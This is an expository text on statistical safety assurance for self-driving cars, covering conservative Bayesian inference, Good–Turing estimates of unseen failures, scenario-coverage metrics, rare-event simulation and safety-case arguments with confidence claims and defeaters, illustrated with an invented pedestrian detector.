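### Adding what the assessor already believes

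An assessor usually has evidence besides the test, such as design reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. The assessor first assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, which gives a "prior" distribution, then uses the test results to update it to a "posterior" distribution. But few people can honestly assign all those probabilities. Zhao and colleagues warn that picking a convenient curve adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the outcome when the data contain few or no failures.

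Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. In the version Zhao and colleagues apply to self-driving cars, when the test has produced no failures, the assessor works as follows.

1. Choose the claim, for example that the failure rate is at most *b*.
2. State a stricter engineering goal *g* and the probability *θ*, before the test, that the system meets it. The assessor also states a lowest rate that anyone could achieve, which becomes important once a failure occurs.
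3. Consider every prior distribution that agrees with these statements. There are infinitely many.
4. Find the one that gives the claim the least support. It places the whole probability *θ* exactly at *g*, the rate at which a system that meets the goal is least likely to produce a clean record. It places the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *b*, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible.
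5. Update this prior with the test.

After *n* trials without a failure, the lowest confidence in the claim that the assessor's beliefs allow is

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-g)^n}{\theta\,(1-g)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n}$$

In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the claim is that the car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the claim, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

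If the claim for the invented detector is at most one miss in 10,000 encounters and the goal is at most one in 100,000, the formula gives these results.

| Belief before the test that the detector meets the goal | Least confidence in the claim after 10,000 clean encounters | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | about 57,100 |
| 50% | 71% | about 32,700 |
| 90% | 96% | about 8,300 |

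These beliefs never support a claim stricter than the goal, however many clean encounters the developer adds, because the assessor has stated no beliefs about rates below the goal.

When failures have occurred, the conservative method can require far more miles than a prior that spreads probability evenly over all rates. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had one fatal accident and calculate the mileage needed to support a claimed rate of about four per billion miles. The even prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even though the assessor began 90% sure of the goal. With 43 deaths and a claimed rate of about nine per billion miles, the even prior requires 6.4 billion miles and the conservative method requires 79 billion.

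The worst prior also depends on the question. The prior that is worst for the claim "at most *b*" may be too favourable for the average failure rate, so an assessor who wants a cautious estimate of that average has to search for a new worst prior. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a worst-case prior from another question leads to optimistic errors.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the probability that the next *m* demands will all succeed under two priors. The uniform prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. The other is the worst prior that gives each of three ranges of failure rates the same total probability as the uniform prior does. Under the uniform prior, it takes 4,602 demands without a failure to reach about 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. Under the worst-case prior, it takes 46,861 when the middle range ends at one failure in 10,000 demands. The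 uniform prior puts nearly all its probability on high failure rates, which a short record without failures rules out. The worst-case prior puts that probability on a rate low enough to fit the record but high enough to reduce the chance that the next 46 demands all succeed.

### Doubts about independence and about updates

Conservative Bayesian inference can also include doubt about the statistical model. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent and lets the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous test failed. In its example, an assessor starts out 75% confident that some software fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. Every failure-free test adds confidence in this claim if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent,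 but if the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation, confidence rises at first and then declines as failure-free tests accumulate.

If test results may be correlated, a very long clean record can favour the explanation that the software is worse. Suppose a clean record has two possible explanations. In the first, the software fails once in 100,000 demands on average, and the results are independent. In the second, it fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands on average, but the results are so strongly correlated that whatever happens on the first demand happens on all of them. Under the second, a clean record of any length is 99.99% probable. Under the first, a clean record of 10,000 demands is about 90% probable, but one of a million demands is only about 0.005% probable. Salako and Zhao mention two practical reasons to be suspicious of a long clean record: the tests may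 be unusually easy, or the method for judging the results may overlook failures.

The model is extreme, since no real detector repeats its first result forever. But a developer who records the same dry route for months may get similarly repetitive results. An assessor who sees an implausibly good record should check how the tests were chosen and scored before asking for more tests.

Zhao and colleagues treat updates in a similar way. Suppose a first version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough for the 95% claim at a prior belief of 90%. The developer then releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the first, the old miles count in full. At 99% certainty, the new version needs another 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million.

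The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the first version needed, because the assessor had a 90% belief that the first version met the strict goal but believes only that the second is probably no worse than the first. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city, with the two cities in place of the two versions. A developer who retrains the detector every month therefore needs good evidence that retraining does no harm, or most of the earlier record will provide little support for the retrained detector.

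### What the log leaves out

The fidelity of operational data is the amount of detail recorded about each success and failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous movement (a false negative). They examine what an assessor loses if the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind.

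If there have been no failures, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the log has a column for the kind of failure. After a single failure, the number needed can differ greatly. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions if the log omits the kind of failure, but about 10 trillion if the log includes it.

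More detail about failures makes the assessor more cautious because a good monitor might fail almost exclusively in one way. Suppose that, under the worst prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs, a good monitor hardly ever allows something dangerous and nearly all its rare failures are unnecessary interventions. Then one false negative is strong evidence that this monitor is not good. A log that records only "one failure" omits that evidence. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never fails in the observed way, confidence drops to zero after one such failure, and no number of later successes restores it.

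When nobody recorded the kinds of failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest. Recording them from the start is better, but it takes care. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation. Salako and Muhammad assume in their calculation that these judgements are correct.

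The earlier example, in which the yellow capes were left out of the labels for two misses, is a simpler version of this problem. The missing detail matters little until the first miss, and by then the recording may no longer exist.

### Whether the prior carries the conclusion

A critic can object that conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer miles because it relies on the assessor's prior opinion. In the example with 69 million miles, the assessor begins with 90% belief in the goal and ends with 95% confidence in the claim. The driving raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1, whereas Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would multiply them by about 19. An assessor who began with 95% belief in the goal would already have the required confidence and need no driving.

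The objection is largely right about where the savings come from. At a prior belief of 50%, the formula requires about 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. The method reduces the required driving only when the assessor's prior belief is above 50%. Salako and Muhammad conceded in 2025 that for ultra-high reliability the prior statements will have to "strongly influence the inference", and added that researchers still need to identify where such statements are justified. Betschinske and colleagues, who rated the ten approaches, judged the threats to validity from Bayesian statistics to be anywhere from significant to none.

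A second criticism is that the word "conservative" overstates the guarantee. Salako and Muhammad (2026) report that Popov compared a Bayesian model that distinguishes a car's modes of operation with a conservative calculation that ignores them, and that the conservative calculation was sometimes more optimistic. They reply that the guarantee holds only for a given statistical model and given evidence, and that the calculation would have been conservative had it included the modes. This answers the mathematical point, but the assessor must still find out which modes, weather conditions or kinds of clothing the model has to include.

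Omitting a prior can also mislead an assessor. Suppose 1,000 companies submit detectors, of which 990 miss 0.03% of pedestrians and ten are nearly perfect. In a test of 10,000 encounters, about 50 of the poor detectors would miss no one, along with the ten good ones. The test would support a claim of 95% confidence for each of these detectors that its miss rate is below 0.03%, yet about five in six would be poor. An assessor who knows that most submissions are poor should use that knowledge, but the classical bound does not take it into account.

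The dispute is therefore about whether evidence supports the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound in long operation. Engineers may have such a history for a simple subsystem that stops the car and contains no learned parts, but they usually don't for a new neural network. Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to question experts and repeating the calculation with other defensible values. The formal methods make a judgement open to review but cannot show that it is correct. For the invented detector, the table shows that 90% belief is enough to accept the claim and 50% is not. Reporting only the first row that passes in a safety case would hide how much acceptance depends on that belief.

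The prior also has to cover real encounters, including the kinds missing from the test. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that the detector misses half of all people in yellow rainwear, which would be enough misses to break the criterion of one in 10,000. Belief in the goal can then be at most 70%. After 10,000 clean encounters, the formula would wrongly raise this to 85% confidence in the claim. As in Young's example, ordinary encounters cannot reduce such a doubt, so it should stay at 30% until the developer stages crossings in yellow rainwear.

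## Estimating the failures that testing never met

When a test exposes a failure, the developer can look for the cause and repair it. The remaining danger comes largely from kinds of failure that never occurred in the test. The number of failures in the test is a poor guide to how many of these unseen kinds there are, and it is better to look at how often the same kinds recurred.

### Two worlds with one surprise per million miles

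Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a self-driving car that encounters an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average. The developer drives it for a billion test miles and fixes every kind of surprise that occurs.

If there are 100 kinds of surprise and each occurs once per 100 million miles, each turns up about ten times during the test. The developer will almost certainly find them all, and if the repairs work, the car is nearly free of surprises. If there are instead 100,000 kinds and each occurs once per 100 billion miles, the test exposes about 1% of them. After the repairs, the car still encounters a surprise every 1.01 million miles on average. Cutting that rate to a tenth would take about 230 billion test miles.

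Real roads probably produce both common and very rare kinds of surprise. Suppose half of all surprises come from 50 kinds that each occur once per 100 million miles, and the other half from 50,000 kinds that each occur once per 100 billion miles. The first billion miles of testing and repair raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 2.02 million. The next billion raise it only to 2.04 million. Koopman calls this limit the "heavy tail testing ceiling". A distribution has a heavy tail if very rare events together make up a large share of the total.

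The ceiling is a problem for the approach in ISO 21448, where developers repeatedly find and address triggering conditions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if unknown hazardous scenarios have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them may cost too much, even if all the evidence about known hazards supports releasing the car.

### The Good–Turing estimate

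Before any repairs, a billion miles produce about 1,000 surprises in either of Koopman's worlds, so we cannot distinguish the worlds by their average rate, but we can by how often each kind of surprise repeats. If there are 100 kinds, each occurs about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, about 990 occur once, about five occur twice, and the rest do not occur.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to use this pattern during their cryptographic work in the Second World War, as Skorski recounts in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021). Their method estimates the missing mass. For surprises on the road, this is the rate at which the car will meet kinds of surprise that have not yet occurred.

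Suppose that surprises of kind *i* occur independently at a rate of *λᵢ* per mile. The probability that this kind does not occur in *T* miles is then e^(−*λᵢT*), and the probability that it occurs exactly once is *λᵢT*e^(−*λᵢT*). Adding up the rates of the kinds that have not occurred gives, on average,

$$\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lambda_i T e^{-\lambda_i T} = \frac{E[f_1]}{T}$$

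where *f*₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once and *E*[*f*₁] is its average over many such tests. The developer can therefore estimate the rate of unseen surprises by dividing *f*₁ by the test distance, without knowing how many kinds exist or how rare they are. If the test consists of *n* encounters, the estimate is *f*₁/*n*.

| After a billion miles, on average | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
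|---|---|---|
| Surprises | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different kinds found | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds that occurred exactly once | 0.05 | 990 |
| Unseen surprises per million miles | 0.00005 | 0.99 |

In the world with 100,000 kinds, the estimate is typically within about 0.03 of the true value. In the world with 100 kinds, about 95% of such tests contain no kind that occurred exactly once, so their estimate is zero. A zero estimate means that few surprises are probably left, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

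With less data, the method can be too coarse for safety targets. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the method's worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/*n*, where *n* is here the number of encounters. With 10,000 encounters, the typical error in that case is 0.8 percentage points, about 80 times the miss rate that the invented detector's 99.99% criterion allows. The error is much smaller when few kinds occur only once.

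Testers can also use the formula to choose where to test next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) applies it to the "interesting" items from each of several sources, to estimate which source is most likely to supply a new one. If 2,000 encounters in a rainy city revealed 12 causes of late detection that each occurred once, and 10,000 encounters in a dry suburb revealed five such causes, the next encounter in the city is about 12 times as likely to reveal a new cause as one in the suburb.

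### Noticing surprises and sorting them

The estimate includes only surprises that somebody notices. If the detector misses a person in yellow rainwear who is waiting at the kerb, the car drives past and the log may contain nothing unusual. If the developer notices only half of all surprises in the world with 100,000 kinds, the estimate falls to about 0.5 per million miles, half of what it should be. The developer needs a way to detect surprises in order to count them, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* argues that a self-driving car also needs to detect them as it meets them to stay safe.

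Engineers must also decide which surprises are of the same kind. If they describe each incident in so much detail that no two match, each of the 1,000 surprises counts as its own kind, even in the world with 100 kinds, and the estimate is too high. If they label every surprise "missed pedestrian", no kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is zero in both worlds. Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case. An engineer could classify that scene by the coat, the reflections or the combination.

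A sensible rule is to treat two surprises as the same kind if one repair would have prevented both. The developer can check this by running the repaired software on both recordings. Koopman's example assumes that each repair removes only one kind. If retraining on varied clothing fixed the detector's trouble with both yellow capes and orange ponchos, they would count as one kind under this rule, and the developer would have fewer kinds to find.

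The car and its surroundings have to stay the same during the count. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, points out that every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. If the developer repairs each kind of failure as soon as it appears, it cannot recur, so in the world with 100 kinds all of them occur exactly once. The estimate is then 0.1 per million miles, about 2,000 times too high. To avoid this, the developer can keep testing the old version, or count only the kinds that first appear in the second half of the test. The second-half count averages less than one with 100 kinds and about 500 with 100,000.

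Finally, the test has to be representative, as it does for the zero-failure bound. Kinds of surprise that occur only in rain cannot appear in dry-weather recordings, so the estimate leaves them out.

### Kinds of encounter that the test left out

The invented detector has had no dangerous misses, so the Good–Turing estimate for dangerous misses is zero and the zero-failure bound is more useful. But the developer can also apply the formula to the types of encounter in the test. Suppose engineers sort the 10,000 encounters by time of day, weather, distance and how much of the person is hidden, and find four combinations that occurred once. Combinations absent from the test then make up an estimated 0.04% of encounters. If the engineers also sort by the type and colour of clothing and find 300 combinations that occurred once, the estimate rises to 3%.

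In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to kinds that have some examples but too few. They call a combination of conditions a state, and define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states with fewer than *τ* examples. With *τ* = 1, it equals the missing mass. They point out that merging states cannot increase the blind-spot mass, so the value for a coarse description is a lower bound on the value for a finer one.

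They also split a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-supported states and its accuracy on the rest. If 3% of encounters involve untested combinations, a detector that is perfect on all the others must still succeed in at least 99.67% of the untested ones to meet a 99.99% criterion. The test provides no direct evidence that it succeeds that often.

Pal and colleagues tried the measure on wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not on driving. In one set of sensor recordings, they first defined states by type of activity, then added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. This raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78 and increased the blind-spot mass. With a still finer description, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found about the same percentage when they sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis, and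 took this as evidence that the method is general. This evidence is weak, because in any hospital, 275 admissions spread over many diagnoses will leave most diagnoses with few examples. They also used each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives unseen states a probability of zero. A Good–Turing calculation would give the same result or a higher one.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that data coverage cannot replace a specification because a specification can cover infinitely many cases in one statement, whereas a training set is a finite list that is necessarily incomplete and may not be representative. After weighting the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends each one, they calculate that only about half still apply without a specification. They add that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases,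 because these are often rarer than others.

The missing mass has a similar weakness, because it measures how often unseen kinds occur but not how much harm they do. Pal and colleagues define a version that multiplies each state's probability by a weight for its consequences. The developer could do the same for surprises by adding up the harm from each kind that occurred once. On average over many tests, this gives the right answer. But suppose that one of Koopman's 100,000 kinds does a million times as much harm as any of the others. It accounts for more than 90% of the expected harm, yet there is a 99% chance that it never occurs in a billion miles, in which case the weighted estimate omits it. An assessor has to find such cases by thinking about what could go badly wrong, because the test record will usually not include them.

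### Coverage of driving-scenario databases

Several groups have tried to measure how completely a database of traffic scenarios covers what happens on the road. Celin, in a thesis for the StreetWise project, estimated how many classes of scenario an automated vehicle may meet, with the methods biologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, assume that a new type of scenario can always be found, so they look for a rule for when to stop searching.

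The rule comes from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. The developer adds an imaginary category, with a chosen probability, to the known ones. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every category has appeared, and repeats the process many times. If 95% of the repetitions finish within a certain number of draws, a database of that size passes the test.

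In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network on 9,841 scenarios to sort them into varying numbers of categories. The table shows how many scenarios the database would need.

| Probability of the imaginary category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
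|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 scenarios are enough only in the top left cell. Roßberg and colleagues call the figures approximate, because they ran 100,000 simulations where full precision would have required trillions. The number of categories makes a large difference in the top row, although Hauer and colleagues had concluded that it makes none. The difference probably arises because finer sorting creates categories with only one or two scenarios, which take about 30,000 draws to reappear reliably. Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable way to choose the number of categories, so a developer could pass the test by sorting more coarsely. They also balanced their data to make left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane about equally common, so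 the category frequencies don't match those on the road.

Passing this test is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the calculation adds only one missing category. If there were 1,000 rare categories, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a database of 30,000 scenarios would probably lack about 50 of them. A Good–Turing estimate would account for all the missing categories.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, measure something else, namely how much of the recorded driving their categories describe. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in, from the same motorway recordings. At least one scenario covered about 75% of the moments in the data. The figure rose to 100% when they added the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", where the ego vehicle is the car under study. They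 warn that a category as general as "driving on motorway" would also cover all motorway driving while leaving out important details.

They also used 18 tags for the type, position, speed and manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles, and found at least ten scenarios for every pairing of tag and category. None of the tags describes the weather. Roßberg and colleagues point out that such a method cannot detect unknown scenarios that the predefined tags do not cover. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) finds the same limitation in studies that group scenarios automatically, whose coverage is only as complete as the list of features used to describe a scenario.

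A list of features lets a developer name what is missing. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) describes a method that works out which combinations of features are possible and checks which ones occurred. In 1,104 hours of simulated driving, divided into 113,767 segments, overtaking never occurred with a red light, and a stop sign never occurred with heavy traffic. The full analysis produced 3,702 unseen classes, too many to examine in detail, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. A Good–Turing estimate would indicate how often unseen classes are likely to occur, but not what they are.

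### Rare-event simulation

Simulation can produce encounters much faster than driving, but most of them are uneventful. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) calculate that estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within about 1% takes ten billion ordinary runs. Rare-event simulation makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for the increase.

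The most widely used method is importance sampling. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 a child runs out from behind a van at dusk, and that the detector misses 1% of these children. The developer puts such a child in half of 10,000 simulated encounters, and the detector misses about 50 of them. Because these children appear in the simulation 5,000 times as often as they occur on the road, each miss counts as 1/5,000 of a miss. The estimated miss rate is 50/5,000 divided by 10,000, or one in a million encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million runs to produce as many misses.

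*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) also describes importance splitting, in which the computer copies runs that come close to failure and continues each copy separately. A one-in-a-million event can then become three successive steps, each with a probability of one in 100. Both methods are hard to set up for complex scenes. The variance of an importance-sampling estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most applications to self-driving cars have used simple scenarios.

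The developer also has to know roughly where the failures are. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a procedure in three stages:

1. A statistical model learns from early runs where safe behaviour turns into failure.
2. The developer draws some of the later runs from the risky region and the rest from normal operation, in case the model is wrong.
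3. The developer weights the results and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen level of confidence, for example 99.9%.

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested importance sampling on a simulated car with a camera-based obstacle detector. They modelled how often the detector finds an obstacle using its results on real traffic images, rather than showing it simulated images, which differ too much from real ones. The model accounts for the obstacle's type, position and orientation, and how much of it is hidden. In the simulation, the car followed another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the leading car braked.

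In 10,000 ordinary simulated runs, the car never crashed. With a sampling scheme that learned from earlier runs, it crashed in 52 of 100, and the estimated crash probability was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error nearly as large. A cruder scheme produced crashes in 748 of 1,000 runs but gave a poor estimate, about 10²⁹ times smaller, because it generated mostly crashes that would almost never happen in reality.

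Their model also leaves out time of day, weather and reflections from the road, which Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge probably affect the detector. Suppose that once in a million such braking events, low sun on a wet road hides the car ahead until it is too late to stop. The true crash probability is then at least one in a million, about 200 million times the estimate. Importance sampling cannot correct this error because it only reweights events that the simulator produces. If all simulated pedestrians wear dark clothes, the developer can calculate a very precise miss rate that doesn't account for pedestrians in yellow rainwear. Koopman notes on his slides that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". DNV likewise states that its bound holds only if the simulator is realistic and the distribution of operating conditions is right.

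### Whether the shape of the tail matters

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the main difficulty is the rarity of safety-critical events in an environment with very many variables. They call this the curse of rarity. They reject the usual focus on long or heavy tails because they consider the shape of the distribution "not essential".

Each training step uses a batch of data to estimate how to adjust the network's weights. If only safety-critical events provide useful information and they make up a fraction 10^(−*r*) of the data, then under Liu and Feng's assumptions the variance of this estimate is at least 10^*r* times what it would be if training ignored the uninformative data. For events that make up one in a million examples, that is a factor of at least a million. They also report that in safety-critical perception, common classes of object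 often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing remedies usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer critical events to learn from.

Koopman's example partly supports them. Neither of his worlds strictly has a tail, since all kinds of surprise within each world are equally common. Repair fails in the world with 100,000 kinds because each kind is so rare that it will probably not occur during the test. Even in a world with only 100 kinds, a billion-mile test would miss most of them if each occurred once per 100 billion miles.

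But the quantity in Liu and Feng's theorem is the combined frequency of all critical events, which is the same in both of Koopman's worlds. That frequency determines how precisely a developer can measure the overall rate of surprises, and a billion miles measure it equally well in either world. Whether repairs will lower the rate depends on how it is divided among kinds of surprise, so the shape of the tail matters to a developer who plans to make the car safe by repairing what testing finds. In the mixed world, the first billion miles help a great deal and the second hardly at all because of this division.

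The number of kinds of surprise that occurred only once can help such a developer choose what to do next. If it is close to zero and the sampling was sound, further repairs of known kinds can remove most of the remaining surprises. If nearly every surprise is new, the money is better spent on measures that work without anyone knowing the next kind. Liu and Feng suggest models that generalise and reason better, and sensors built into the road. The independent radar and the lower speed limit in rain suggested earlier for the invented car are also such measures.

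## Writing the doubt into the safety argument

An assessor can consider a doubt about unseen failures only if somebody records it, and many doubts are never recorded. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes a hypothetical safety meeting before a flight trial. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment can work in a certain flight profile. Nobody can answer, because the equipment's procedures came without operating specifications. The project managers knew about the gap but did not think it needed attention after the design phase. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too many tasks at once, but he keeps quiet because he isn't sure whether distraction matters for safety.

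Leong and colleagues propose keeping such "plausible-but-uncertain" concerns on record until someone learns enough to settle them. They try this on a published example safety analysis of an aircraft braking on a runway. They use a checklist drawn from more than 30 safety-related topics and find three concerns that the example does not make obvious. Bad practices may distract the pilot, a wet runway may keep the automatic brakes from detecting touchdown, and the ground crews may lack training for emergencies. They add the first two directly to the hazard analysis. They keep the concern about training on record because a team designing an aircraft may know nothing about the people who will staff the runway.

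The checklist includes weather and lighting but not clothing, so it would have helped with yellow rainwear only if someone had asked how rain changes what pedestrians wear. Leong and colleagues also warn against relying on it too much. A test driver at the invented company might have noticed the car braking late for a road worker in a yellow jacket and dismissed it as a one-off. To keep that observation, the company needs a place in the safety case where people can record a doubt without proving it first.

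### Reading an argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, which presents the argument as a top-down diagram. Rectangles contain goals, which are the claims. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how several smaller goals support a larger one. Circles contain evidence, which the notation calls solutions. Shapes at the side hold assumptions and the context a reader needs to interpret a goal. Part of the argument for the invented detector might contain these elements.

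| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The detector reports at least 99.99% of pedestrians in time for the car to brake |
| Context | The operational design domain is town streets by day and night, in dry weather and in rain |
| Assumption | The windscreen in front of the camera is clean |
| Strategy | Argue separately about the requirements, the data, the design, the test results and the handling of problems that appear in use |
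| A smaller goal, about the test results | The detector meets its target on the test recordings |
| Solution | The report on 10,000 encounters without a dangerous miss |

The strategy follows Burton and Herd, who divide the argument for a learned component into these five parts.

The boxes beside a goal can change what it means. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation for SimLingo, a driving system that also follows instructions in words. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. One piece of context is that SimLingo runs in a simulator called CARLA, and another is that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. A reader who skips these boxes could mistake a claim about a simulation for a claim about public roads.

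### Context, evidence and inference

The diagram shows which statements support which, but it doesn't show how much confidence each link deserves. In 2011 Hawkins and colleagues proposed a second argument for that purpose, which Burton and Herd adopt. The safety argument links claims to evidence, and a separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust the links. The two connect at "assurance claim points", places in the diagram where the author asserts one of three things:

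- the context is valid
- the evidence is sound and appropriate
- the inference from the evidence or smaller goals to the larger goal is justified

At each point the author has to give grounds for the assertion, identify the assurance deficits (gaps in knowledge that limit confidence) and argue that they are too small to cause concern.

The doubt about yellow rainwear affects the context, because the domain includes rain but the description of encounters leaves out clothing. It also affects the inference from the detector's performance on the recordings to its performance on the road. It does not affect the evidence, since the detector reported all 10,000 people in time. If a second laboratory ran the same recordings and got the same result, the evidence would be stronger, but the doubt would be just as large.

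*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) identifies six such points in an argument for a pedestrian detector. Two of them are whether the test data are sufficient and whether the test results support the performance claim. Any failure on a realistic test image directly reveals a weakness, but a representative test set can still contain no critical rare cases, and a good overall score can hide a systematic fault.

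To look for such a fault, they trained a small network on street photographs and identified internal feature maps, intermediate outputs that respond to particular patterns, that were active mainly for the lower half of a person. They then masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich. Ten of these maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases when the lower body was visible, but in only 5% to 25% when it was masked. A network that depends heavily on legs could pass a test in which few pedestrians stand behind parked cars. However, the experiment measured activity inside the network, not missed pedestrians, and in the paper's example image the network still found a woman whose lower half was masked. The result is a reason to question the inference from the test, and counting the pedestrians missed behind real obstacles would show whether the concern is justified.

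### Burton and Herd's table for pedestrian recognition

Burton and Herd apply the same method to a pedestrian detector that has an extra check for out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data). They grade each doubt on the scale described earlier. Level 3 covers doubts about whether the evidence is complete, and level 4 those about whether anyone understands the structure of the system and its surroundings. The table below restates their five entries in simpler words.

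| Assertion in doubt | Problem | Uncertainty | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the developer has defined the possible inputs well enough | Nobody fully understands what counts as a pedestrian | Potentially severe, possibly ignorance at level 4 | Detect all obstacles, restrict the environment, keep collecting observations in use |
| Inference that the detailed requirements are complete | The measured properties may not reflect the weaknesses that cause harm | Level 3 | Systematic safety analysis based on test results |
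| Context for the extra check | Without a good definition of normal inputs, "out of distribution" has no clear meaning | As in the first row, and the network is hard to interpret | As in the first row |
| Evidence that the check works | Out-of-distribution inputs are hard to define and rare | Confidence limited at levels 3 and 4 | Dedicated tests, including artificial and altered images |
| Inference that the check makes the system safer | Nobody knows how much such inputs contribute to the failure rate | Severe | Experiments on whether such inputs cause errors and how often they occur |

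A good test result for the check may not justify much confidence, for the reasons given in the last three rows. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 images that it considers unfamiliar, and the check flags 950 of them. The statistical uncertainty is small, with a 95% interval from about 93.5% to 96%. But 900 of the images show animals, furniture and other objects, and the check flagged 890 of these. The other 100 show people in unusual clothing, and it flagged only 60. If the developer had collected equal numbers of each kind, the same check would have scored about 79%.

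Neither score is wrong. To choose between them, the developer would have to know what proportion of inputs on the road are unfamiliar, and nobody can measure that without first deciding what counts as unfamiliar. If the training data contain ten people in yellow safety vests on dry days, one engineer might call a person in a yellow cape in the rain unfamiliar and another might not.

Even a perfect score would leave the last row of the table unresolved. The check helps only if unfamiliar inputs cause many of the misses, but Zimmermann and colleagues found that most of their detector's misses were in images that did not look unusual. Burton and Herd add that failures caused by unfamiliar inputs are hard to separate from failures with other causes.

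An assessor can avoid the problem of definition by asking for a narrower claim that a developer can test, such as "the check raises an alarm for at least 90% of people in yellow rainwear". However, this claim no longer covers conditions that nobody has listed, and covering those was the main reason for having the check.

### Defeaters and how a safety case settles them

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, its evidence or the step between them might fail. Engineers often begin it with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case claims that its battery holds enough charge for the flight, "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

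*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater by their target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false, such as "unless the detector mistakes yellow capes for road signs". An undermining defeater gives a reason to doubt the evidence, such as "unless the people who labelled the recordings overlooked some pedestrians". An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, such as "unless the test encounters differ from real ones in ways that affect detection". Each type needs a different response. For example, relabelling a sample of the recordings would address the doubt about labels but not the other two.

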